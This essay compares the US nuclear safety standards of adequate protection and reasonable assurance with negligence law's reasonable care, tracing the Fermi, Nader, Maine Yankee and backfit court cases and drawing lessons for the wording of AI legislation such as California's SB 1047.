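# Adequate protection, reasonable assurance and reasonable care: the nuclear safety standard and AI legislation

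## What a legal safety standard has to settle

American law has several set phrases for how safe a dangerous activity must be. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the federal law on civilian nuclear power, a reactor must give the public "adequate protection", and the agency that licenses reactors must have "reasonable assurance" that it does. Negligence law, under which injured people sue those who hurt them, requires "reasonable care". In 2024, California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have put safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. The bill required reasonable assurance until August, when legislators changed the wording to reasonable care. The governor vetoed it a month later.

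To a lay ear the phrases sound much alike. They come apart under five questions, which any legal safety standard has to answer or leave for someone else to answer:

1. How much risk does the law allow?
2. How sure must someone be that the risk stays within that level?
3. Does the cost of a precaution count?
4. Who decides, and who bears the burden of proof?
5. Does the decision come before any harm, or after it?

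### The level of risk and the confidence in it

A legal safety standard has to settle both the level of risk it allows and the proof needed to show that something meets that level. The two are easily confused, but a road bridge shows the difference. On 28 January 2022 the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into the park below, with a bus and four cars on the deck. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed a corroded steel plate in one of the legs, and its report, *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, January 28, 2022* (2024), lists the failures that led up to the collapse.

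The bridge had a posted weight limit of 26 tons, according to an earlier NTSB report. That limit is a level, because it sets how heavy a vehicle the city would allow. The proof behind it was a load rating, an engineer's calculation of the weight a bridge can safely carry. The NTSB's *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* (2024) describes three errors in the 2014 calculation. The engineers did not properly account for holes and lost metal in the legs, used the wrong factor for the legs' resistance to buckling, and assumed too little asphalt on the deck. The construction plans called for 3 inches of asphalt, but NTSB investigators measured between 4.75 and 6.625 inches near the legs after the collapse. A correct calculation would have closed the bridge, and by the day it fell the proper rating was three tons, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported.

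A safety law has to specify both a level of safety and how confident we must be that it has been met, because a strict level can rest on weak evidence and strong evidence can show a low level of safety. If the city had cut the limit to 13 tons without redoing the calculation, the rule would have been twice as strict but based on the same bad evidence, and a 13-ton truck would still have weighed more than four times what the bridge could safely carry at the end. Another city might have excellent measurements showing that its bridge carries its traffic with almost no margin.

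The same bridge shows why the burden of proof matters. Nobody had to show that it was safe to keep open, and the NTSB found that it stayed open because nobody evaluated it properly. If the rule had been that a bridge closes unless its owner can show a sound load rating, the lack of a proper evaluation would have closed it. Responsibility was also divided. The city owned the bridge and was responsible for its safety, contractors inspected it, and the state transport department could close it or post a lower weight limit but could not order repairs.

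The last two questions are whether an owner may skip a precaution because it is expensive, and when safety is judged. In nuclear law, cost may not lower the level of adequate protection, a rule that came out of court cases in the late 1980s. By contrast, a reasonably careful person may take the burden of a precaution into account. On timing, a legislature can require approval in advance, or it can let people act and hold them liable if someone gets hurt. Inspecting a bridge already in use falls between the two.

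### The words of the Atomic Energy Act

The best-known words in American nuclear safety law sit in a provision about paperwork. Section 182(a) of the Act, which is part of the U.S. Code's *License applications*, lists what an applicant for a reactor licence must hand over: technical specifications, the kind and source of the nuclear material, the place of use, and anything else the regulator needs in order to find that the use of the material

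> "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public."

The regulator must also find that the use accords with the common defence and security. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court read the section to require the regulator to make a positive finding of adequate protection before it licenses a reactor to operate.

Congress set no numerical safety standard in the Atomic Energy Act. *Expectations for New Reactor Reviews* (Brown, 2018), a memorandum to staff from the director of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of New Reactors, points out that the Act does not define "reasonable" or "adequate". The agency has long inferred from other wording in the Act, such as "unreasonable risk" and "minimize danger", that the law tolerates some risk. Courts have agreed that the law does not require zero risk, and have left the agency wide discretion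 to decide what is adequate as the technology changes.

"Reasonable assurance" comes from other parts of the Act. Section 185(b), on licences to both build and run a plant, requires reasonable assurance that the company will do both in line with the licence, the Act and the agency's rules. The U.S. Code's *Hearings and judicial review* combines the two phrases into "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Congress used the combined phrase again in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to make nuclear licensing more efficient. The NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025) reprints the passage.

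According to Brown, adequate protection governs what a reviewer has to address, and reasonable assurance governs how much checking the reviewer does. An application that complies with the applicable regulations normally satisfies the adequate protection standard. He describes reasonable assurance as "confidence based on a reasonable review", not a guarantee. He told reviewers that they need not ask for details that would barely change the margin when a design is far inside a regulatory limit, but that they will probably need some independent analysis when the margin is thin. As with the bridge, the level of safety is different from the confidence that it has been met, but a generous margin makes up for some imprecision in the proof. Brown wrote this guidance for one office, with help from the agency's lawyers, and his interpretation does not bind a court.

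### The regulator and its licences

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing in January 1975, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC oversees plants from site selection to dismantling. Lutz and White (2024), in *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, count 94 operating power reactors cooled by ordinary water, which supply nearly 20% of US electricity.

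A company can get a licence for a nuclear power plant by two routes. On the older route, it obtains a construction permit, builds the plant and then needs a separate operating licence. On the newer route, a single combined licence covers construction and operation. On both routes, NRC staff check that the application is complete, then examine the plant's safety case and environmental effects and the company's finances. Members of the public can contest the application. An expert body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reports separately on each power reactor, and its report is public except for any classified material.

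A licence is permission with conditions. Under the U.S. Code, the technical specifications in the application become part of the licence, the applicant swears to the application's contents, and the holder cannot transfer the licence without the NRC's written consent. Under the Code's *Revocation of licenses*, the NRC may revoke a licence for a material false statement, for failure to build or run the plant as the licence requires, or because it learns of facts that would have justified refusing the original application.

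The regulations under the statute are changing quickly. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules to carry out a May 2025 presidential order, as POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes. Another 2026 rule lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency's position that every statutory requirement still applies. Only Congress can change the words of section 182(a), but if compliance with the regulations normally counts as adequate protection, changing the regulations can change how much protection is required in practice.

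### AI developers and state bills

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses a common definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (models that can serve many different tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. The word "could" marks a difference from the nuclear case, because supporters and opponents of nuclear power agree that a damaged reactor core can release radioactive material, while experts still dispute which harms an AI model might cause and how likely they are. A statute also needs a more precise boundary than "highly capable", and SB 1047 defined the models it covered by the scale and cost of training them.

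A bill binds nobody until the legislature passes it and the governor signs it or lets it become law. A state statute typically imposes the same duties on every company of a certain kind with a sufficient connection to the state, and Congress can displace it with a federal law. A federal reactor licence is an official decision about one plant and one applicant, and the applicant may not operate the plant without it. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to take precautions and document them, but could then have released its model without waiting for an official to find it safe.

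### The three phrases against the five questions

The table shows what each phrase settles on its own. Its last column follows California's model jury instructions. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024) defines negligence as doing something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or failing to do something such a person would do. The judge formulates that standard and the jury applies it to the facts, according to *CACI No. 400. Negligence*. The person suing has to prove the carelessness, the harm and the link between them, according to the Shouse Law Group, a California law firm.

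| | Adequate protection | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How much risk?** | More than zero; the NRC sets the level, and the Act gives no number | Open: another phrase must name the level | Whatever risk remains after a careful person's precautions |
| **How sure?** | Open: the NRC pairs it with reasonable assurance | Less than certain, on the strength of a reasonable review | No set degree; the test looks at conduct |
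| **Does cost count?** | It may not lower the level | Open | It can, as part of what a careful person weighs |
| **Who decides, and who must prove it?** | The NRC decides; the applicant must supply the evidence | Whoever the statute names; in nuclear law, the NRC | Judge and jury; the injured person must prove the case |
| **Before or after harm?** | Before operation, and throughout the life of the licence | Usually before, since it concerns future conduct | The duty applies beforehand; a court usually judges afterwards |

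The middle column has the most gaps because "reasonable assurance" specifies little more than a degree of confidence. The Atomic Energy Act also specifies the level of protection required, which agency judges it and when. A legislature that uses the phrase in another law has to specify these itself and may choose differently, for example by letting a company judge its own assurance. Legislatures can also adapt "reasonable care" by taking the words from negligence law and giving a public official the power to enforce them before anyone is hurt.

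Nobody appears to have established that the drafters of SB 1047 took "reasonable assurance" from the Atomic Energy Act, and a shared phrase is weak evidence of borrowing. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of them on the safety rules for power plants, but did not trace the wording of bills. A common objection to comparing the two fields is that AI is intangible software, changes fast and has been in private hands from early on, while nuclear technology is physical and began under state control. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can still be useful, because finding out why a nuclear rule would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

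## The 1961 Fermi reactor case: what a licensing finding must show

The first contested licence under the Atomic Energy Act was for the Enrico Fermi nuclear power plant at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 miles from the centre of Toledo, Ohio. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to the AEC in January 1956 to build and run the plant. Three labour unions tried to stop the project, and their case settled how sure the regulator must be that a reactor is safe before construction starts, and how sure before the reactor runs.

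### A new kind of reactor close to a city

The Fermi plant was a fast breeder reactor. In any reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which releases heat and more neutrons. In this one the neutrons would travel at about 10,000 miles per second, much faster than in ordinary reactors. Some of them would turn a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel. The U.S. Supreme Court said the reactor would produce about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it consumed. Liquid sodium would carry off the heat, and sodium can burn or explode when it touches air or water.

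Engineers had little experience with such machines. On 29 November 1955 an experiment at the AEC's small breeder reactor in Idaho went wrong, and part of the core melted. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, describes how the accident weighed on the review of the Fermi plant. On 6 June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the AEC that there was too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. The committee asked for a programme of experiments. One member, the Harvard engineer Harvey Brooks, was about 95% confident that the experiments would supply the missing assurance, but he put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50%. Brooks was bothered most by the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new technologies surprise their designers and that seemingly trivial details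 can turn out to affect safety.

The AEC's staff were more hopeful, and in August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a construction permit. Harold Vance voted in favour while saying that the AEC did not yet have the assurance it would ordinarily want: "It may be some time before reasonable assurance can be obtained." He thought the chances of solving the problems were very good, and he feared that waiting would delay an important programme.

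The AEC also had an interest in the outcome because it promoted nuclear power. In June 1956, while the application was still pending, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. Walker (2000) concludes in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* that AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

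On 31 August three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Their reasons included safety and the labour movement's preference for publicly owned power over private utilities. The AEC held hearings from January to August 1957, then upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that decision aside in 1960. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court on 12 June 1961, and the permit stood.

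### Two findings with different degrees of confidence

Everyone in the case agreed that the AEC had to find adequate protection before it let the reactor operate, and that it had to make some finding about safe operation before construction. They disagreed about how strong the earlier finding had to be. The appeals court had required the same definitive finding at both stages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the AEC could leave the definitive finding until the second, and it set out the procedure in roughly these steps:

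1. The company applies for a construction permit. It may leave out technical information that it cannot yet supply, but it must list what is missing, explain why, and say when it will produce it.
2. The AEC decides whether it knows enough for reasonable assurance that a company can build and run "a facility of the general type proposed" at that site without undue risk. It must also be satisfied that the missing information will arrive. It can then issue a provisional permit.
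3. The company builds the plant at its own financial risk.
4. The company files a full hazards report on the final design. The advisory committee investigates and reports in public, and opponents can have a hearing.
5. The AEC decides whether the final design gives reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public. This is the point at which it makes the finding of adequate protection.
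6. If the AEC grants the licence, the operator raises the power in stages to the full 100,000 kilowatts, with a public hearing at each stage.

At step 2, "reasonable assurance" concerns a general type of reactor and rests on incomplete information, while at step 5 it concerns one finished design. The AEC had written in its 1959 decision that the degree of reasonable assurance sufficient for the permit would not be enough for the operating licence. Even within nuclear law, then, the amount of confidence the phrase requires depends on what the regulator is about to allow. The permit allows only construction, which exposes no one to radiation because the reactor has no fuel.

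The Court gave several reasons for accepting this arrangement. Reactor technology was changing fast, so a problem that looked insoluble in 1956 might be solved during construction. The AEC had written the regulation itself, and the Court gave its interpretation the respect courts customarily gave an agency's practical reading of its own rules. The congressional committee that supervised the AEC had heard about the two-stage practice many times and never suggested changing it. The AEC had also used the same procedure for all nine provisional permits it had granted for developmental power reactors.

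Industry complaints also helped the government's case. While Congress was drafting the 1954 Act, utility executives objected that a company might spend a fortune on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. Congress left the wording unchanged, which the Court took to mean that a construction permit did not promise an operating licence.

The appeals court had also held that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city. The Supreme Court found no such rule in the Act or the regulations. The AEC had considered distance from a city as one of the facts in its safety finding.

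### Money already spent

Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He read the Act to require the safety finding before construction, because the Act treated a construction permit as a licence for nearly all purposes and required a finding of adequate protection for licences. He also quoted the AEC's admission that nobody had "positively established" that a reactor of this kind could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant quantities of radioactive material. Douglas took this to mean that the reactor's safety was still an open question.

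His practical objection has held up better than his reading of the text. He argued that once a company had spent millions, momentum would be on its side. The regulator would also be reluctant to let the investment go to waste, since "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same fear during the 1954 debate on the bill.

The majority replied that the government and the company both conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment when it ruled on the operating licence, and that the company had known from the start that it might lose everything. The Court also declined to assume that the AEC would exceed its powers. The concession meant that the law gave sunk costs no weight. But a rule against considering money does not stop officials from feeling pressure, and the majority offered no evidence that they would resist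 it. The AEC's records give some support to Douglas, because Mazuzan and Walker found in them that promotional hopes were already influencing the commissioners in 1956, when the company had spent about $8 million and had not broken ground.

Before the case reached the Supreme Court, Congress had already made it harder for the AEC to overrule its experts quietly. The AEC had refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the advisory committee's report, and had offered one to the congressional committee that oversaw it only in confidence. In 1957, as Walker recounts, Congress gave the advisory committee a statutory basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC could still allow construction before making the definitive safety finding. The newer combined licence puts the main safety review before construction,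 which is closer to the order Douglas wanted.

The AEC licensed the Fermi reactor in 1963, and the reactor started up that August. On 5 October 1966, loose zirconium plates inside the vessel blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity outside the plant. The reactor restarted in 1970, and in 1972 the company decided to close it permanently. Brooks had worried about this kind of failure, in which a small part has a large effect. But the AEC had the actual design when it licensed operation and still did not foresee the blockage, so the accident does not show that the Court chose the wrong order for the findings.

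### How technical rules fill in the standard

The Supreme Court had decided when the AEC must make its finding, but it said little about what evidence would support one. Two 1975 D.C. Circuit decisions did more to settle that question.

The first came from a petition by Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth. They wanted the AEC to shut down twenty operating plants or cut their power. They argued that nobody had shown that the plants' emergency core cooling systems would work. These systems are the pumps, pipes and tanks that flood the core with water if the normal coolant escapes. A district court dismissed their first lawsuit in June 1973. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1973), the judge held that the legal test was "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Nader and Friends of the Earth then took the same arguments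 to the AEC and appealed when it refused to close the plants.

The D.C. Circuit's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) traces the requirements from the statute down to numbers that an engineer can check:

| Source | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Adequate protection of public health and safety |
| The AEC's interpretation of the Act | Reasonable assurance of that protection |
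| General Design Criterion 35 (February 1971) | A system that provides "abundant emergency core cooling" |
| Interim Acceptance Criteria (June 1971) | In a calculated accident, the metal cladding around the fuel stays at or below 2,300°F; no more than 1% of it reacts with water or steam; the core keeps a shape that water can still cool; the system goes on removing heat for an extended period |

Nader and Friends of the Earth argued that a plant could meet the numerical criteria without providing "abundant" cooling, so the AEC needed to make a separate finding on the broader rule, Criterion 35. The court disagreed because the AEC had issued the numerical criteria to put Criterion 35 into practice, and both served the same statutory standard. A finding that a plant met the numerical criteria was therefore enough to satisfy Criterion 35.

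The 1961 decision supports the court's reasoning less strongly than its opinion suggests. The court wrote that the Supreme Court had "squarely sustained" the AEC's reading of adequate protection as reasonable assurance. But the parties in 1961 had agreed that a finding of reasonable assurance about the final design satisfied the Act, and they disagreed about timing. The D.C. Circuit itself noted, in a footnote in its second 1975 case, that the Act did not explicitly require a finding of reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger the public. That requirement came from the agency's rules. The sections of the Act that now contain the phrase were added later.

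Detailed rules appeal to regulators because an engineer can calculate a cladding temperature and compare it with a limit, whereas nobody can measure whether protection is "adequate". A rule also lets the agency argue a technical question once, with all the experts present, instead of at every plant. The hearings on core cooling ran to more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The petitioners relied on testimony from some witnesses who thought the interim criteria were too weak. The court answered that if such testimony obliged the AEC to shut down plants, the agency could hardly ever consider stricter rules without having to close the reactors already running.

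Still, the decision gives limited reassurance about the plants' safety. The judges asked whether the AEC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully in refusing to close the plants, and did not decide whether the cooling systems would work. Most of the expert testimony supported the AEC. Nader and Friends of the Earth had also stayed out of the proceedings that produced the criteria, which counted against them when they later challenged the criteria.

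### Compliance and its limits

A dispute over the Maine Yankee plant near Wiscasset, Maine, tested whether meeting the rules is enough by itself to support a finding of safety. Two citizens' groups had agreed in writing that the plant complied with the Act and the regulations, but they would not agree that it was safe. They argued that the agency had to weigh the remaining risks separately before it could find reasonable assurance.

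The risks were small on the evidence of the time. The groups accepted that someone who spent a year at the plant's boundary would receive about as much radiation from its normal discharges as on one return flight between New York and Los Angeles. They also accepted that nobody had proved such doses harmless and that harm might take a long time to appear.

In *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit upheld the licence. It held that the Act does not require perfect assurance, which neither the technology nor public policy would allow. The agency did not have to repeat for each plant the work that had gone into its rules. But the court also held that meeting the rules does not automatically make a plant safe enough. Compliance supports the finding unless something about the particular plant suggests that the rules do not cover its risks. Opponents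 could try to show such circumstances, but they could not use a licensing case to attack the rules themselves. The court also relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, under which the agency had weighed the plant's remaining risks against the need for its electricity.

The rule that cost may not lower adequate protection, which may seem to conflict with that weighing, came later. In 1975 the judges read the two statutes together, and both sides had agreed that the radiation risk at issue was not substantial.

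Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but worried about the method. If compliance is normally enough, he wrote, officials may stop looking for warning signs at individual plants, and opponents without much money may be unable to collect the evidence needed to make them look. He also noted that the science behind the limits could be badly wrong, a risk no rule can fully deal with. His preferred safeguard was a power to suspend licences when new evidence appeared, with a threshold challengers could realistically meet.

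Bazelon also acknowledged that closing a working plant is far harder than blocking a proposed one. The Maine Yankee case supports this. The citizens' groups asked the court only to reopen the proceedings and limit the plant to 75% of full power in the meantime, because of the asserted need for its electricity. This was a different pressure from the one Douglas had described, which came from money already spent.

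### What an applicant must file and prove

The Maine Yankee record illustrates the kind of evidence behind a finding. The company filed its licence application and a Final Safety Analysis Report, which it amended during the review, and exchanged letters with the agency's staff about them. The staff wrote a safety evaluation, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sent the agency's chairman a letter on the plant's safety. The rest of the evidence was oral testimony and the written agreement with the opponents.

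Under the regulations in force in 1975, the agency had to find from all this that the company had built the plant in line with its permit, its application, the Act and the agency's rules, and that the plant would operate in line with them. It also had to find reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger public health and safety. Finally, it had to find that the licence would not be "inimical" to public health and safety or to the common defence and security. The agency's appeal board treated the finding of reasonable assurance and the finding about harm to public health as the same, and the D.C. Circuit saw no need to separate them.

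The agency's hearing rules put the burden of proof on the applicant. In practice, the burden is lighter once the applicant has shown that it meets the regulations, because an opponent must then point to something unusual about the plant. The company building the Fermi plant had to satisfy the agency, after a public hearing, that the finished reactor was safe enough to run, and opponents did not have to prove that it would melt down. The reactor had to stay idle until the agency was satisfied, however much it had cost.

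## The 1987 and 1989 backfit cases: why cost may not lower adequate protection

Engineers keep discovering hazards and inventing better equipment after the NRC has licensed a reactor. The agency must then decide whether to make the owner change a plant that it has already found safe enough to run. A change that the NRC requires to a licensed plant's design, equipment or operating procedures is called a backfit. Backfits can be expensive, because the owner may have to shut the reactor down during installation. Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires adequate protection, does not mention cost, and for years the NRC, the industry and its critics disagreed about whether the agency could consider it. The D.C. Circuit settled the question in two cases, in 1987 and 1989.

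### The 1970 rule and its critics

The AEC issued the first backfit rule in 1970. The rule let the agency require a backfit that would provide "substantial, additional protection which is required for the public health and safety". This test did not apply when a plant fell short of its licence or of the agency's rules, and the agency apparently always required owners to correct such faults.

The D.C. Circuit recounted in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) that the rule had critics on both sides. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission found that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The NRC's own Regulatory Reform Task Force had the opposite complaint. Its chairman, James Tourtellotte, reported in 1985 that the staff's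 backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars, made plants harder to run and in some cases might have made them less safe.

The two complaints are compatible, since an agency without a method can both miss necessary changes and demand useless ones. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990) reprints a 1985 notice in which the NRC admitted that it had rarely invoked the rule formally. The agency found it difficult to tell how far, if at all, it had applied the rule's standard.

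### The cost test of 1985

The NRC published a proposed replacement in November 1984 and received 57 sets of comments, 30 of them from utilities. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a science advocacy group, argued that the Act did not allow the agency to consider cost. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, argued that it did, and wanted the NRC to count everything from engineering work to the price of replacement electricity. The Department of Energy thought the NRC had broad discretion to weigh cost, except when a plant under construction needed a backfit to meet the adequate protection test.

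NRC commissioner James Asselstine proposed a rule that would have made risk as low as reasonably achievable. The industry objected that owners of plants the NRC had already judged safe enough would have to keep defending their licences. The NRC rejected the proposal and warned that if regulators did not consider cost, regulation would become a quest for a "risk-free plant".

The final rule, section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations (10 CFR 50.109), appeared on 20 September 1985. It allowed a backfit only if it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and if that increase justified the cost. The NRC had to analyse each proposal under nine factors:

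1. the aim of the backfit
2. the work the owner would have to do
3. the change in risk to the public
4. the effect on workers' exposure to radiation
5. the cost of installation and maintenance, including time out of operation
6. the effect on safety of making the plant more complicated
7. the burden on the NRC
8. differences between plants
9. whether the measure was temporary, and if so why the NRC should impose it

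The cost test did not apply to a backfit that would bring a plant into compliance, or to one that the NRC had to impose immediately to prevent "undue risk", its other term for a lack of adequate protection. A footnote covered less urgent backfits that were still necessary to prevent undue risk. For these, the NRC could consider cost only when choosing among acceptable solutions.

The rule therefore seemed to exclude cost from decisions about adequate protection. But in an explanatory statement published with the rule, the NRC said the exceptions did not cover "new or modified interpretations" of undue risk. The agency would enforce its existing requirements regardless of cost, but it would apply the cost test when considering whether to require more for adequate protection.

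UCS challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit in November 1985. It mainly argued that the Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost in a backfit decision. It also objected that the nine-factor analysis left out the money a backfit would save by preventing an accident, and that the rule encouraged too much reliance on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various chains of failures are and how much harm they would do. A second petition attacked the NRC's staff manual, which gave plant owners a right to appeal but the public no chance to comment. The court decided the case on the main argument alone.

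### The two tiers of the Act

Judge Abner Mikva's majority opinion of 4 August 1987 rejected UCS's reading of the Act and struck down the rule anyway. He found two levels of protection in the Act, with a different rule about cost for each:

1. Section 182(a) requires adequate protection. The NRC must decide which precautions this takes without considering cost.
2. The NRC must then impose those precautions on every applicant and licence holder, again whatever they cost.
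3. Adequate protection is less than absolute protection, so a plant that provides it can still become safer.
4. Section 161 allows the NRC to order these further improvements but does not oblige it to.
5. Since the NRC may decline to order them, it may also let cost influence the decision, and may even run a strict cost-benefit analysis.

Steps 1 and 2 were more contested, and no single argument for them is conclusive. The court began with the statute's text, which mentions only health and safety. It noted that Congress had called for cost-benefit analysis in the Flood Control Act of 1936 and so knew how to require it. But the court conceded that "adequate" gives the agency some discretion, and that this discretion could reasonably extend to factors other than safety.

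It then turned to history. Congress made the production of nuclear material a government monopoly in 1946 because it was so dangerous. In 1954 Congress admitted private companies under strict regulation, and nothing in that year's amendments or their legislative history suggested that cost should count. Silence is weak evidence, but officials addressed the subject directly in 1974, while Congress was debating the law that created the NRC. Senator Abraham Ribicoff asked the AEC's director of regulation whether the agency ever let cost stand in the way of the newest safety devices. The director replied that the first decision was about safety, and "If it costs additional money, it costs additional money." When an industry witness wanted the agency to show that new safety requirements were worth their cost, Representative Chet Holifield told him that this would undoubtedly involve some changes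 to the Act. These exchanges are useful but indirect evidence of what Congress meant, because they took place twenty years after it wrote section 182(a).

The Supreme Court's Fermi decision gave the D.C. Circuit only limited support. Fermi concerned money a company had already spent on a reactor, and the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that the Supreme Court had not ruled on the cost of new precautions. The agency's own past decisions gave stronger support. In the 1973 Maine Yankee licensing case, opponents asked the agency to weigh the plant's risks against its benefits as part of the safety finding. The agency refused, reasoning that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed", and left that weighing to its environmental review. In 1979 the NRC's general counsel advised the commissioners that they would have to overturn the 1973 decision before they could balance cost against adequate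 protection. In 1987, therefore, the court was holding the agency to its own earlier reading of the Act.

Step 4 rests on section 161, which authorises the NRC to act to "minimize danger to life or property". Section 182(a) already obliges the NRC to provide adequate protection, so section 161 would add nothing unless it allowed the agency to go beyond that.

### Why the 1985 rule failed

The court could conceivably have read the 1985 rule as consistent with the two tiers, but declined to because of the explanatory statement and a passage in the NRC's brief. In the brief, the NRC said that if it were considering a stricter meaning of "no undue risk", it would first ask whether the benefits justified the cost to licence holders. Once it had adopted the stricter standard, no owner could use expense as a reason not to meet it. The judges thought this still let the NRC consider cost when defining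 adequate protection. An agency that makes every owner meet a standard can still choose a weaker standard because a stronger one would be expensive.

The judges struck down the whole rule and the manual chapter that went with it. They called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose. Until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024, courts often deferred to an agency's reading of a statute, but these judges saw no need to do so because they thought the Act was clear.

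Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the NRC could weigh cost in the upper tier and that it had to clarify its rule. He gave the best argument against UCS's view that cost can never count. Suppose a new safety device is cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If cost could not count, the NRC would have to require the device in every plant, which might force some old ones to close, or in none, which would deny the neighbours of new plants a cheap improvement.

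But Williams would not join the majority on section 182(a). The NRC claimed to ignore cost when it set standards for adequate protection, so he thought nobody had asked the court to rule on the point. He also thought the majority's rule could be dangerous. He imagined an energy shortage so severe that closing nuclear plants would cause an economic shock worse than those of the 1970s. A very expensive precaution might then save fewer lives than would be lost because of the shortage. Williams compared the Act, as the majority read it, to a "suicide pact", because the NRC would have to require the precaution anyway.

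His procedural point is weaker, because the passage in the NRC's brief shows that the agency did plan to consider cost when it set a new level. The energy example is harder to answer. The court adopted the 1973 view that adequate protection depends only on the risk from the plant itself, which would also exclude deaths from a power shortage. Williams accepted that such a shortage was remote and that Congress could amend the Act if one occurred.

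### The 1988 rule

The NRC did not appeal, because it regarded the ruling as fully in line with its own policy. It published a new version of section 50.109 in the Federal Register (1988) on 6 June. It kept the cost test for ordinary backfits and, in slightly different words, the nine factors. The main change was an exception for decisions about the level of adequate protection itself.

| Reason for the backfit | What the NRC must find | Does cost count? |
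|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The change is necessary to bring the plant into line with its licence, the NRC's rules or orders, or the owner's written commitments | No |
| Adequate protection | The plant needs the change to provide adequate protection | No |
| A new level of adequate protection | The NRC is defining or redefining what level is adequate | No |
| Improvement beyond adequate protection | The change would substantially increase overall protection, and the increase justifies the cost | Yes |

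The new rule also required the NRC to order any backfit needed for adequate protection. The 1985 rule had exempted such backfits from the cost test but had not required the agency to order them.

In practice, the first question is usually whether a backfit is needed for compliance. Most of the backfits that the NRC imposed on individual plants in the first year of the 1985 rule were compliance backfits. But owners and the NRC can disagree about what compliance requires. In 1988 the NRC asked owners to recalculate metal fatigue in a pipe connected to the reactor's cooling system, because layers of water at different temperatures might strain it in a way that earlier calculations had missed. The staff treated this as compliance with an engineering code, but some owners believed they had never committed to the latest edition. Allison and colleagues explain that the owners did the calculation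 voluntarily, so nobody had to settle the disagreement.

An industry group, the Nuclear Utility Backfitting and Reform Group, feared that the two exceptions for adequate protection would exempt so much that the backfit rule would have little effect. It wanted the NRC to delete one as redundant. The NRC answered that the exceptions cover different situations. The first applies when a plant complies with the safety rules but new information shows that those rules give less protection than everyone had assumed. The second applies when the NRC changes its mind about how much protection is enough.

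An improvement beyond adequate protection has to pass two tests. Allison and colleagues note that the increase in safety must be substantial, even if the change would save the owner money. If it is, the NRC then asks whether the cost is justified. It counts reduced harm to the public as a benefit and subtracts savings, such as those from fewer unplanned shutdowns, from the owner's costs. The rule does not require numerical proof that benefits exceed costs, and the NRC may consider factors that are hard to quantify.

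The backfit rule may change under the presidential order of May 2025, which calls for stringent thresholds for design changes during construction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. But a new rule would still have to keep the two tiers, because the court derived them from the Act.

### The 1989 ruling

UCS went back to court, arguing that the new rule had the same defects as the old one. It wanted "objective criteria" for distinguishing changes that adequate protection requires from changes that go beyond it. It said that without them, nothing would prevent the NRC from considering cost in that decision. UCS also objected that the cost-benefit test was biased towards cost, that the NRC's method for it was arbitrary and that the rule violated the public's right to take part.

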